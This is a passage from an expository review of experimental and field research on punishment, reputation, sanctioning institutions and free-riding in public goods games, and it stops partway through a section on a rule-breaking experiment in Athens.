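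A player who contributes DM 2.50 gets 83 pfennigs back, so the net cost is DM 1.67. Missing out on help once costs DM 4. Contributing is therefore more profitable if it raises the chance of receiving help in the next round by at least 42 percentage points, or by less if people remember free-riding for longer.

All groups then played four more public goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of the groups that no more helping rounds would follow. Contributions fell in those groups but not in the others, so the students were giving at least partly to protect their chances of getting help.

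Punishing a free-rider by refusing to help saves the donor DM 2.50, but the refusal also goes on the donor's own record. Someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it was selfish or a response to free-riding, so it can damage the donor's reputation.

### Missing, false and unlinked records

The students in Milinski and colleagues' experiment had unusually good records of each other's behavior. Each student kept the same name in both games, and before anyone decided whether to help, a public screen showed the recipient's past choices in both.

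Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, gave 120 students two names each to test how much the link between the two games matters. Students used one name for all the helping rounds and some of the public goods rounds. They used the other name only in public goods rounds, and nobody deciding whether to help them saw what they had done under it. Half the groups used the linked name first and half used it second.

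| Share who contributed | Under the linked name | Under the unlinked name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linked name first | 63% | 44% |
| Unlinked name first | 66% | 48% |

The same people gave less when their choices could not affect their reputations, but their contributions did not drop to zero, so reputation was not their only reason for giving.

In practice, records are also incomplete and sometimes wrong. Suppose that donors in Milinski and colleagues' game always help people whose latest record shows a contribution and never help those whose record shows none. If donors treat everyone without a record alike, contributing still earns a player more than free-riding as long as fewer than 58 percent of records are missing. For false records, the limit is 29 percent. A false record does twice as much damage because it denies help to a contributor or gives it to a free-rider, while a missing record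 only makes donors treat the two alike. Real donors are less strict, so real systems probably tolerate fewer errors.

In *Effects of co-players' identity and reputation in the public goods game*, Sampaio, Freitas and colleagues (2023) matched 759 participants with pre-programmed co-players. Participants contributed more when the co-players had a record of cooperating and less when they had a record of free-riding. Participants could not check these records, so false ones would presumably have influenced them just as much. Names and photographs affected contributions only when combined with a record.

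### Reputation and fines together

If losing help already deters free-riding, a group should need fewer fines. Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski tested this in 2006 with a 20-round experiment in which players could choose between groups with different rules. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* reports that players increasingly moved to the group that had both fines and helping rounds. They spent about two thirds less on punishment than players who could use only fines, but the fines they did impose were harsher.

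This suggests that players dealt with ordinary free-riding by withholding help and saved fines for the worst offenders. Since players chose their own groups, part of the improvement may have come from cooperative people joining the same ones.

The reward and reputation experiments differed a good deal in what players could find out about each other.

| Experiment | Contributions linked to a lasting name | Who saw a player's rewards or help | Who saw whom a player fined |
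| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sefton and colleagues | No | Nobody | Nobody |
| Rand and colleagues | Yes | The recipient | The recipient |
| Milinski and colleagues | Yes | Everyone | No fines |
| Rockenbach and Milinski | Yes | Everyone | Nobody |

None of these designs let bystanders see whether a player had punished a free-rider, so players could become known for generosity but not for punishing.

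### Do punishers earn a good name?

Punishing may not leave punishers worse off if onlookers reward them. In Rand and colleagues' game, groupmates can give each other 12-token rewards. A contributor who spends 4 tokens to fine a groupmate would break even if the fine raised the chance of receiving one such reward by about 33 percentage points.

In an experiment published in 2015, Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary tested whether onlookers reward people who punish selfishness. Bystanders saw how a third person reacted after one player divided money selfishly with another. They were more likely to reward someone who had punished the selfish player than someone who had done nothing, and more likely still to reward someone who had helped the victim.

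Rewarding punishers also costs money, so bystanders may leave it to others, which would recreate the second-order problem. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2016 that bystanders can favour punishers out of self-interest, because punishing selfishness signals trustworthiness. It does so, they argued, because punishing is a smaller net loss for people who already have reasons to be trustworthy. In their experiments, participants decided how much money to entrust to someone who could return some of it or keep it all. They entrusted more to people who had punished a selfish stranger, and those people did return more. When people could also signal by helping someone directly, they punished less, and punishment became a weaker sign of trustworthiness.

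The punishers in both experiments were outsiders who had lost nothing. In a public goods game, the punisher is usually a contributor who has just lost money because of the free-rider, so onlookers may see the punishment as revenge. Toko Kiyonari and Pat Barclay studied public goods games in 2008 and found that players supported people who rewarded contributors. But players did not reward people who punished free-riders, or fine people who failed to punish them.

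Punishers can also profit from being feared. In Hilbe and Sigmund's model, donors help punishers because they know they will be punished if they refuse. When everyone cooperates, punishers have no chance to show that they would punish, but Hilbe and Sigmund point out that occasional mistakes give them one. Where people want a good name, helping seems to earn more goodwill than punishing, so a reputation for punishing is likely to leave punishers better off mainly where people meet often enough for others to remember the threat.

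## Laboratory tests of institutions that punish on the group's behalf

Contributors who fine free-riders pay to do so, and the people they fine may retaliate. A group might do better to have a rule or an official impose the fines. In the four-player example, an automatic fine of 12 tokens for keeping everything would cancel the gain from free-riding. The free-rider would have nobody to retaliate against, and three contributors could not each impose a fine when one was enough.

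Officials have to be paid, usually before anyone knows whether there will be free-riders to catch. Each player would like the others to pay the officials, so the second-order free-rider problem returns as free-riding on their pay. The group also has to trust whoever sets the fines, because an official can fine the wrong people or keep the money.

### Paying into a fund

Yamagishi studied the problem of paying for punishment in 1986 with groups of four in Japan. Members could contribute to a public good and pay into a separate fund, which the experimenter used to fine whoever had contributed least. Someone who expects the others to free-ride gains little by contributing first, but may gain by paying into a fund that makes them contribute.

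The people who trusted others least were the most willing to pay into the sanctioning fund. *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (Ostrom, 2000) reports the same pattern from experiments in the United States, Switzerland and Japan, and adds that these people often became strong cooperators once sanctions existed. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 American groups and got the same main results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there was no fund. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid into the fund, though Yamagishi had predicted they would.

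Yamagishi's result may be compatible with Balliet and Van Lange's finding that punishment works best in trusting societies. Balliet and Van Lange compared how societies respond when people fine one another, while Yamagishi looked at which individuals would pay into a common fund for punishment. Distrustful people may like such a fund because, once it has money, it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish.

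### Agreements with and without fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people could govern themselves by making agreements, fining one another, or both. Their game resembled a shared fishery. Players divided their tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token and a common resource that paid well at first but less as the group put more tokens in. Free-riding in this game means overusing the common resource, whereas in a public goods game it means contributing too little.

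The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later summarised the results in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), giving each group's return from the resource as a share of the maximum. These are the averages for players with 25 tokens a round.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum return, before fees and fines |
| --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% |
| Fine one another | 39% |
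| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Design their own fines, in groups that did so | 93% |
| Design their own fines, in groups that declined | 56% |

When players could not talk, fees and fines used up everything that punishment had gained. Some players who had been fined also took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on moderate users they suspected of fining them. Groups that talked once and could then fine one another kept 69 percent after these costs, only 7 points more than groups that talked before every round and could not fine anyone. The groups also differed in how often they talked, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines.

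Nothing forced players to keep their agreements. They used the discussions to work out the best joint plan and to scold unnamed cheaters. They broke their promises in 13 percent of decisions.

The last two rows of the table come from six groups of experienced players who were given the chance to set their own rules. Four of the groups agreed on how much each member should invest and on a fine of between 10 cents and $1, and their members then broke the agreement only 4 percent of the time. The rules may not be the reason, because these groups chose to adopt them, and groups able to agree on a fine might have cooperated well without one.

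*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* later tested fines and informal agreements in a public goods game with nonlinear returns. The agreements increased cooperation considerably, but fines between players did not, whether or not the players could also make agreements. This fits the finding of Alsobay and colleagues that a chat window mattered more than any other feature of the game.

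### Voting on the rules

Unlike a voluntary fund, a binding vote avoids the second-order problem. In the four-player example, a selfish player earns 20 tokens if everyone free-rides and 32 if a system of automatic fines makes everyone contribute. That player would vote for any system costing less than 12 tokens a head, because the others would have to pay their share too. In the laboratory, though, the experimenter enforces the result of the vote, whereas outside it somebody has to collect from the losing side.

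Groups can also vote to limit who can be punished. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman let groups at Brown University decide whether members could fine low contributors, high contributors, both or neither. No group ever allowed fines on high contributors. Most eventually allowed fines on low contributors, and a minority never allowed any fines. Banning fines on high contributors would remove the punishment that did so much damage in Athens and Muscat. But American students rarely punish high contributors even without a ban, so it is uncertain whether groups in those cities would vote the same way.

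Voting may also change how people respond to a rule. To separate this effect from that of the rule itself, DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, had 40 groups harvest a shared resource. Some groups voted on conservation rules and others had rules imposed on them, and only some groups of each type could enforce the rules with fines. Cooperation was strongest in groups that voted on the rules and could enforce them, and it continued after the experimenters removed the fines. It was weakest in groups that could enforce imposed rules. Fines therefore seem to work better when people regard the rule as their own, at least within one session.

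Cost matters to voters as well. In *State or Nature?* (Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), players chose between informal sanctions, which they imposed on each other, and formal ones, which a scheme imposed automatically on terms the players could set. Formal schemes were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost, but lost this advantage when players had to pay a fixed charge. A follow-up by the same economists, *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, made the scheme depend on voluntary effort by the players. This left a second-order free-rider problem, but a smaller one than the original, and enough players kept making the effort when it cost little compared with the benefits of the public good.

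### Choosing between groups with and without sanctions

People can also choose a rule by moving to a group that has it. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the best-known test of this in 2006, and *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes it in detail. The 84 participants formed seven populations of 12 that stayed together for 30 rounds. Each round, every participant joined a group with sanctions or one without, and played a public goods game with whoever had made the same choice.

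The fund multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result among the group's members, so each token returned 0.13 to its giver if all 12 joined the same group. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these on their groupmates, and each token spent either took 3 tokens from a groupmate or gave them 1. A player could earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. The members imposed the sanctions themselves, so the experiment tests whether people will accept a system of fines but not whether they will hand fining over to an official.

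In the first round, only 37 percent of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned 38.1 tokens on average, against 44.4 in the other group. Free-riders earned 30.2 with sanctions and 49.7 without. From about round five, however, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without. By round 30, 93 percent of participants were in the group with sanctions and gave an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while the few left in the other group gave nothing.

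When participants moved from the group without sanctions to the group with them, 80 percent raised their contributions, and 27 percent went straight from giving nothing to giving everything. They had good reason to contribute more, since free-riding was expensive there, but it is harder to explain why 63 percent also began punishing as soon as they arrived, when they could have left that to others. Gürerk sees this as conformity to the local custom, much as in Henrich and Boyd's model. Following the custom also became cheaper as fines grew rare, and towards the end, contributors who punished earned less than 2 percent below those who didn't.

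In follow-up experiments in the same thesis, a group that could only punish did as well as one that could also reward, whereas cooperation in a group that could only reward started fairly high and then declined. Participants who learned how earlier sessions had turned out were less reluctant to join the group with punishment and reached full cooperation sooner, with fewer fines. Some of the initial loss therefore came from people not knowing how the system would work out.

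Because the original experiment had only seven populations, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated it in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* with 1,008 participants, using 12 populations in each of seven European cities. They followed the original procedure closely, except that the Nuremberg sessions took place online because of the pandemic. The table compares earnings in the two groups, with a minus sign where the group with sanctions earned less.

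| City | Chose sanctions in round 30 | Average contribution there, out of 20 | Earnings lead before round 5 | Earnings lead after round 5 | Earnings lead in round 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | −4.5 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | −4.8 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | −6.7 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | −3.4 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | −7.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
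| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | −7.8 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | −6.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Before collecting data, Lo Iacono and colleagues set three conditions for a successful replication. In the last round, at least three quarters of participants had to choose sanctions, with a majority doing so in significantly more than half of the populations, and both contributions and earnings had to be significantly higher with sanctions. Five cities met all three. Oxford failed on the share of participants and on earnings, and Warsaw only on earnings. Valencia passed, although its players gave only about half of their tokens and the advantage in earnings took more than ten rounds to become reliable.

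Unlike in the original experiment, participants in the new one showed no general aversion to sanctions, and between 53 and 69 percent chose them in the first round. The early losses recurred in every city. At the rates in the table, a member of the group with sanctions needed about 12 later rounds to recover them in Bologna and 3 in Zurich.

Committed free-riders tended to end up in the group without sanctions, so the gap in earnings doesn't measure what sanctions would do for a fixed set of people. But groups without enforcement nearly always decline towards zero contributions, so the gap is probably close to that effect. A bigger limitation is that all seven cities are in Europe, because the pandemic forced Lo Iacono and colleagues to drop New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. They cite a similar experiment in Turkey by Gürdal and colleagues that supported the original findings. This is encouraging,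 because fines had raised contributions only slightly in an Istanbul experiment where players could not leave the group.

### Fining people who don't pay

Traulsen and colleagues based their experiment on Sigmund and colleagues' model, in which people keep paying for a punishment pool only if it also fines those who don't pay for it. In groups of five, each player could stay out and receive 40 cents, or take part and decide whether to put 50 cents into a fund that multiplied contributions by 3.1. Players could also pay 50 cents in advance for a "police" that took €1 from every free-rider for each person who paid. In some groups they could instead wait to see who had contributed, then fine free-riders themselves at the same prices. From round 11 of 25, contributors who had not paid for punishment faced the same fines as free-riders.

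When the police were the only means of punishment, players rarely paid for them in the first ten rounds, but most did once the police also fined players who didn't pay for them. When players could also fine each other personally, a majority paid for the police in 87.5 percent of the last ten rounds, and personal fines almost disappeared.

No player could easily stop paying for the police, because refusing while the other four paid saved 50 cents and cost €4. Yet if everyone had contributed and nobody had paid for the police, each player would have earned €1.05 a round instead of 55 cents. Players in groups with only the police earned about 51 cents, compared with up to 79 cents in groups with only personal fines. Much of this loss comes from the price of the police, which Traulsen and colleagues took from the model. They note that if they had made the pool cheap, they could not have told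 whether players wanted stability or higher earnings.

A pool with a limited budget also needs a rule for whom to fine first. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, argued for fining people who don't pay into the pool before people who free-ride on the public good. In their experiment, groups of four played the game from the four-player example for 15 rounds, with 9 extra tokens each round that they could pay into a pool. The pool took everything from the worst offender, then moved on to the next worst until its money ran out.

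At a punishment ratio of 1 to 1, four full payments provide 36 tokens for fines. A lone free-rider has 44 tokens to lose, so fining that one person can use up the whole pool and leave nothing for fining non-payers. People then notice that they can stop paying without being fined, and the pool shrinks. If the pool is used to fine non-payers first, paying is the safe choice, and there is money to fine a free-rider when one appears.

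When each token paid into the punishment pool bought one token of fines, players paid much more into pools that fined non-payers first, but contributions to the public good were high only if the pool then also fined free-riders. When each token bought three tokens of fines, four full payments bought 108 tokens of fines, and it no longer mattered whether the pool fined non-payers or free-riders first. At this ratio, contributions were lower with a pool that never fined non-payers.

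However, the best pools did not make their groups richer. Full contributions earn the group 48 tokens a round more than no contributions, but four full payments into the pool cost 36, so enforcement takes three quarters of the gain even if nobody needs fining. Players kept paying after everyone was contributing fully, because anyone who stopped would be the first target. The pool ended up with a surplus, which raises the question of who keeps it.

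### A leader who keeps what is left

*Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) tested a leader as the solution. Each group had five followers, who could each put 100 tokens into a fund that doubled them and divided the total among the five. A follower was 60 tokens better off keeping the 100 than contributing them. Followers then decided whether to give the leader 20 tokens, and the leader could spend any of this money on fines, at a ratio of 2 to 1, and keep the rest. In a comparison condition, the experimenter supplied the money for fines instead.

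A leader could spend in steps of 20 tokens, so it took two followers' payments to deter a free-rider but only one to make not paying the leader a losing choice. The leader also had an incentive to punish both offences, since fining non-payers brings in money and fining free-riders gives followers a reason to pay.

Leaders who depended on their followers punished more. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but 8 of the 27 groups with funded leaders averaged over 80 percent of full contributions, and none of the 18 others did. The arrangement worked very well in some groups but badly in most. An earlier experiment by Delia Baldassarri and colleagues found high cooperation under leaders who did not depend on followers' support, which Ozono and colleagues suggest was because some of those participants knew each other.

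The outcome depended on whom the leader fined.

| Leader fined | Number of leaders | Contributions and support | Leader's average lead over followers, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both free-riders and non-payers | 10 | Highest | 5.2 |
| Free-riders only | 7 | Lower | 18.8 |
| Non-payers only | 5 | Lower | 42.8 |

Leaders who fined both free-riders and followers who withheld support from the leader earned more than those who fined only free-riders, and their followers earned the most. So a self-interested leader can be good for the group. But leaders who collected support and ignored free-riding earned about as much, at their followers' expense, so a selfish leader had no clear financial reason to choose the policy that was better for the group.

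The leaders chose their own policies, so part of the difference may be due to followers who were already cooperative. In another experiment in Gürerk's thesis, team leaders chose between rewarding and punishing their teammates. Almost all chose rewards at first, but most ended up choosing punishment, and cooperation eventually collapsed in teams with rewards.

### A tax that returns the money

A scheme with a fixed formula leaves an official nothing to decide, and it can avoid destroying money. The economist Josef Falkinger proposed one in *Efficient private provision of public goods when by rewarding deviations from average* (1996). The government taxes people who contribute less than average and subsidises people who contribute more. In the version that compares each player with the rest of the group, player i receives

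tᵢ = s × (gᵢ − average contribution of the other players)

where s is the rate that the government sets, and a negative tᵢ is a tax. The transfers always add up to zero, so the scheme needs no budget.

Putting one more token into the fund costs a player 1, returns a, and raises the transfer by s. A player therefore earns more by contributing whenever s is greater than 1 − a, which is 0.6 in the four-player example. The table uses s = 0.7.

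| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver earns | Each free-rider earns | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 28.7 | 30 | 116 |
| 2 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 104 |
| 1 | 22 | 23.3 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

In the row with three givers, the free-rider would earn 44 tokens without the scheme. The other three gave 20 on average, so the free-rider pays a tax of 0.7 × 20 = 14 and ends with 30. Each giver is 6.7 tokens above the average of the other three and receives 4.7. If the free-rider gave 20 tokens instead, all four players would earn 32. Switching from free-riding to giving earns a player 2 more tokens in every row, so full contribution is the dominant strategy. The group totals are the same as in the game without enforcement, because the scheme only moves money between players.

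The free-rider still earns more than each giver in this example, and only a rate above 0.75 reverses that. Players who compare themselves with their groupmates might therefore resent free-riders even though free-riding is no longer profitable.

*A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Private Provision of Public Goods*, an experimental test of the idea, reports that the scheme raises contributions and can make the efficient level a Nash equilibrium. In a game like this one, the government doesn't need to know *a* exactly, since any rate of 1 or more is enough. If each extra token adds less than the one before, however, too high a rate would lead people to contribute too much. The scheme also assumes an accurate record of what everyone gave and the power to collect the tax, which are the two things hardest to arrange outside a laboratory.

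### Rare heavy fines or frequent light ones

Officials seldom detect every free-rider. If they catch one with probability p and impose a fine F, the expected fine is p × F, and a player who cares only about average earnings will contribute if this is at least 12 tokens. A fine of 12 tokens with certain detection, 24 with a one-in-two chance and 48 with a one-in-four chance should therefore all work equally well, provided players can pay them. Inspections cost money and a heavier fine may not, which is a reason to inspect rarely and fine heavily. But a lone free-rider has only 44 tokens, so no fine can deter free-riding if the chance of detection is below 27 percent.

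*Deterrence or Punishment?* (August 2026) reports an experiment that varied the probability and size of fines while keeping the expected fine the same. Players in a repeated public goods game faced a low chance of a high fine, a medium chance of a medium fine, a high chance of a low fine, or no punishment. All three schemes raised cooperation, and the medium one raised it most. Most of the increase came from players anticipating fines rather than reacting to fines they had received.

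The three schemes would have done equally well if only the expected fine mattered, and the rare heavy fine should have done best if players simply disliked risk. Perhaps some players ignore unlikely fines and others aren't deterred by small ones, in which case a middling scheme would deter more people. With only three schemes, the experiment can't identify the best combination of likelihood and size, and the ranking might change with a larger or smaller expected fine. Unlikely punishment had failed in Sousa's experiment, but here the heavier fines may have made up for the low chance of detection.

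Outside the laboratory, one of the two parts is also easier to observe. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach point out that governments usually publish the size of a fine, but how intensively they monitor is much less visible. People who underestimate the chance of detection will free-ride until they learn otherwise, so a government that wants to deter them has to make its inspections known.

### Mistakes and bribes

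An official who sometimes fines contributors by mistake weakens deterrence as much as one who misses free-riders. If contributors receive the fine with probability q, contributing pays only when

(p − q) × F ≥ 12

With a one-in-two chance of detection, a fine of 24 is enough if the official never fines a contributor. If one contributor in ten is fined by mistake, the fine has to be 30. A group of four full contributors would then lose 12 tokens a round to mistaken fines, a quarter of what it gains by cooperating, unless the official returns the money to the group. Recording errors do less harm under Falkinger's scheme. Recording a contribution of 20 tokens as 15 moves 3.5 tokens from that player to the others, but the average reward for contributing stays the same as long as errors are as likely to be too high as too low.

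Dishonest officials are harder to deal with. Suppose the fine is 20 tokens and detection is certain, but the official will look away for 10. A free-rider then gains 12 tokens, pays 10 and keeps 2. The official earns nothing from people who contribute, so a corrupt official prefers a group with some free-riders in it. Raising the fine helps only if the bribe rises too, and it also makes the official's silence more valuable to free-riders.

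Bribery was impossible in these experiments' punishment pools because a computer or the experimenter applied the rules. The closest evidence on corruption comes from the five leaders who fined only the followers who did not pay them. Those followers could not vote out their leader or move to another group, whereas players in the voting and migration experiments could escape a bad rule in these ways.

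## Field evidence on how communities deal with free-riders

Players in the laboratory can do only what the experimenter allows, which usually means paying to take money from a free-rider. People who hunt together or share a pasture can also complain, gossip, stop helping the free-rider or move away. Guala (2012) argued in *Reciprocity* that they nearly always choose one of these responses, which require less sacrifice. He reviewed ethnographic and historical records and found no evidence that people who accept a loss to punish others sustain economic cooperation in small societies.

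This is compatible with the laboratory results if one treats the games as measuring devices. Researchers can then use fines to measure how strongly people resent free-riders and to find out what provokes the resentment. Guala accepts this use of the games and agrees that the resentment is real. But many researchers also claim that the games show how neighbours keep each other cooperating in ordinary life, by giving something up to punish free-riders. Only evidence from outside the laboratory can support that claim. Guala compares the resentment to electromagnetism, a real force that can lift heavy objects but has little to do with why aeroplanes fly.

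### Two kinds of cost

Guala's main opponents defend strong reciprocity, the theory that many people reward cooperation and punish free-riding even when they lose by it. Whether the field evidence supports them depends on what counts as a loss. Punishers lose in absolute terms if they give up more than they get back from punishing, and in relative terms if they do worse than group members who left the punishing to others.

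In the four-player example, a contributor who spends 4 tokens on a fine gets 8 back if the free-rider then gives 20. The punisher therefore bears no absolute cost, but does bear a relative cost of 4, because the other two contributors gain 8 each without paying. If the three contributors split the 4 tokens between them, each gains 6.7 and the relative cost disappears. Villagers who punish together can therefore enforce their rules without anyone making a sacrifice.

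### Ridicule, gossip and confiscated meat

One of Guala's main cases comes from Colin Turnbull's 1961 book about the Mbuti of central Congo. Mbuti hunters stand in an arc with their nets while the women drive animals towards them. On one hunt a man named Cephu, who had a poor place in the arc, secretly set up his net in front of the others and killed the first animal to flee. When the others noticed, they insulted and laughed at him. At a meeting in the camp, a headman quietly invited him to leave if he was too important to hunt on equal terms. Cephu's few families could not hunt alone, so he apologised and gave up the meat. The others then searched his family's huts and emptied his wife's cooking pot. Later, one of them took the family some food.

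The group punished Cephu materially by taking his meat, but this destroyed nothing because other families ate it. In the four-player game, by contrast, a 12-token fine destroys 16 tokens. The group also confronted Cephu together, so nobody ran much risk of retaliation.

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded how the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen of Botswana criticise and punish one another. In a reply published with Guala's article, she counted six costly cases out of 124, three about land, two about sex and one about removing an ageing leader. People mostly ignored shirkers and despised the few who often punished harshly, calling them "biting things". The Hadza of East Africa told the anthropologist Frank Marlowe that they usually deal with a lazy or stingy person by moving camp. In Detroit, Chaldeans reproach each other openly over small matters such as recycling but gossip about serious ones,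 which protects them from the offender's anger.

Guala thinks that people avoid punishing alone because it starts feuds, and that small societies have too much revenge rather than too little punishment. When experimenters let players retaliate, about a quarter of fines provoke a counter-fine. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, a fight between two men tends to escalate, and the village usually splits unless the elders can control it.

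### The replies

Gächter replied that punishment should be rare wherever it works. In his 50-round experiment with Renner and Sefton, players used 14.2 percent of their opportunities to punish in the first half of the game and 5.1 percent in the second, when they were giving an average of 17.6 of their 20 tokens. From round 19, the group with the median level of contributions punished nobody, and its members gave all their tokens. Gintis and Fehr made the same point about tax, noting that the average American taxpayer never pays a penalty for evasion, yet nobody doubts that prosecuting evaders matters.

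Guala answered that supporters of strong reciprocity had once presented costly punishment as an established fact and were now explaining why nobody could see it. Gächter's argument is sound, but it means that a low number of punishments can't settle the question, because punishment may be rare either where everyone fears it or where nobody would punish. These communities differ in how they respond when someone does free-ride. Cephu's group punished him the same day, but it acted collectively.

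Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson objected that joint punishment can still be costly. Among the Aranda of central Australia, the elders decided on an execution and sent young men to carry it out. In two recorded cases, the dead man's relatives thought the execution was unjustified and killed the young men. These cases show that punishers sometimes risked their lives for the group, but not that they did so to stop free-riding. Christopher Boehm found reports of execution in 24 of 50 foraging societies. The victims were mostly people who terrorised the group, such as sorcerers and repeat killers, and only one society was reported to have executed someone for cheating over meat. Groups often gave the task to a close relative of the offender, who would otherwise have been the person most likely to take revenge.

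Joseph Henrich and Maciej Chudek largely agreed with Guala that individuals punishing separately do not uphold norms in small societies. They denied that their research programme had ever depended on the opposite view, and pointed to its models of reputation, signalling and joint punishment.

Nikos Nikiforakis argued that small societies are a poor place to look for punishment of free-riders. People there meet again, so a free-rider has a reason to retaliate and a punisher may lose a useful friend. Punishment could be rare among neighbours and still matter among strangers. Pieter van den Berg and two colleagues questioned whether supposedly easy alternatives, such as expulsion, are easy, since an expelled person may come back to cause trouble. They also noted that students are reluctant even to report a lazy member of a group project, which suggests that complaining has drawbacks too.

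Nobody has measured the burden on punishers well enough to settle how large it is, but the replies did narrow the disagreement. Guala grants that anger at free-riders helps to create and maintain institutions that punish, and insists only that the successful ones keep that burden small.

### Punishment in 60 societies

Individual cases can't show how common a practice is, so *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* (Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of ethnographic passages about offences and sanctions from 60 mostly nonindustrial societies. At least two people classified each of the 3,961 passages. The study counted a society as having a form of punishment if at least two passages clearly described it.

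By this measure, an estimated 94 percent of societies had third-party punishment, in which someone other than the victim punishes the offender. Victims punished offenders in 67 percent. People punished on behalf of the wider community in about 90 percent of societies, on behalf of relatives in 39 percent, and on behalf of friends or allies in 9 percent. In a preliminary follow-up covering 1,176 passages about punishment on behalf of the community, about 38 percent described formal institutions such as courts, and 27 percent described punishment without them.

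These figures are evidence against the view that small societies rarely punish on behalf of the group. They are compatible with Guala's view, because Garfield and colleagues count ridicule and exclusion as punishment, and in most of their cases the community acted together or approved the act. Garfield and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether punishing left the punishers worse off. The sample is also not limited to free-riding, since its offences include murder, adultery and sorcery. Victims are hard to separate from third parties in cases of free-riding, because everyone who contributes is a victim.

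Passages from societies with more specialised work and political offices described more punishment on the community's behalf and less by victims. This correlation across societies can't establish that specialisation changes how people punish. Ethnographers are also more likely to write about a public beating than about someone being ignored.

### Games in small-scale societies

If strong reciprocity is part of human nature, people outside universities should punish too. Henrich and colleagues tested this in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. They used the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an unfair offer costs both players money, and a third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker can pay to take money from someone who divided a sum selfishly.

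*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports that people in every population it studied punished to some degree, and did so more as the divisions became more unequal. In four populations, including the Maragoli of Kenya and adults in rural Missouri, more than 60 percent of people rejected very low offers, while in others only a small minority did. In 6 of the 14 non-student populations, some people also rejected offers of more than half the money. Populations that punished more also behaved more altruistically.

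Henrich and Chudek add that in this project, communities of fewer than about 50 people did little or no costly punishing. This fits better with the idea that people acquire the habit in larger societies, where they deal with more strangers, than with the idea that costly punishment sustained the small bands in which humans evolved. Some evidence suggests that they learn it young. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, which found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and how social norms influence it.

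Such games can show that people other than students are willing to punish, and how much that willingness varies across societies. They can't show what causes the variation, because researchers did not assign people to societies. Guala calls them "experiments in the field" rather than field experiments because, as in the laboratory, participants play an unfamiliar game and the experimenter decides how they can respond. Neither game involves a public good.

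Anonymity is another limit, because villagers seldom deal with people they can't identify. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* (2024) reports games at four community sites that tracked who punished whom. At three sites, people tended to punish those who punished them, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.56. At the fourth, punishment was too rare to show a pattern. This mutual punishment looks more like a grudge than the enforcement of a rule, though the games can't show how the grudges began.

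### Forests, shrimp traps and elected monitors

Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) tested whether people's choices in games are related to what they do at work. They studied 49 groups of Bale Oromo herders in Ethiopia who managed forests together. In the games, a little over a third of the herders were conditional cooperators. Groups with more conditional cooperators planted more trees, even after the researchers controlled for many other influences. These groups also put more effort into monitoring the forest, which takes time and mostly benefits other people.

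Brazilian shrimp fishers cut holes in their traps to let young shrimp escape, but each fisher would catch more by cutting small holes while the others cut large ones. Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found that the fishers who contributed most in a public goods game also cut larger holes.

This is good evidence for using the games to measure cooperation. It is weaker evidence about cause, because herders whose group has managed a forest well for years have learned to expect cooperation and may bring that expectation to the games. The games measured cooperation and not punishment, so the Ethiopian case for enforcement depends on the link with monitoring.

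Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) had 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives play a public goods game in which a single monitor could fine the others. They randomly assigned some groups to elect their monitor and others to get one by lottery. Monitors raised contributions, and elected monitors raised them more. Because the assignment was random, the election itself probably made the difference. This agrees with the laboratory finding that fines work better when people have voted for the rules. The random assignment covered only the game, though, so the experiment can't establish that elections would improve the day-to-day running of a cooperative.

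### Breaking a rule on purpose

To learn how often people punish an offence, Loukas Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had experimenters commit offences in a central underground station in Athens. The experimenters littered or stood on the left side of the escalators, which people keep clear for those in a hurry. Bystanders did not know that they were part of an experiment.

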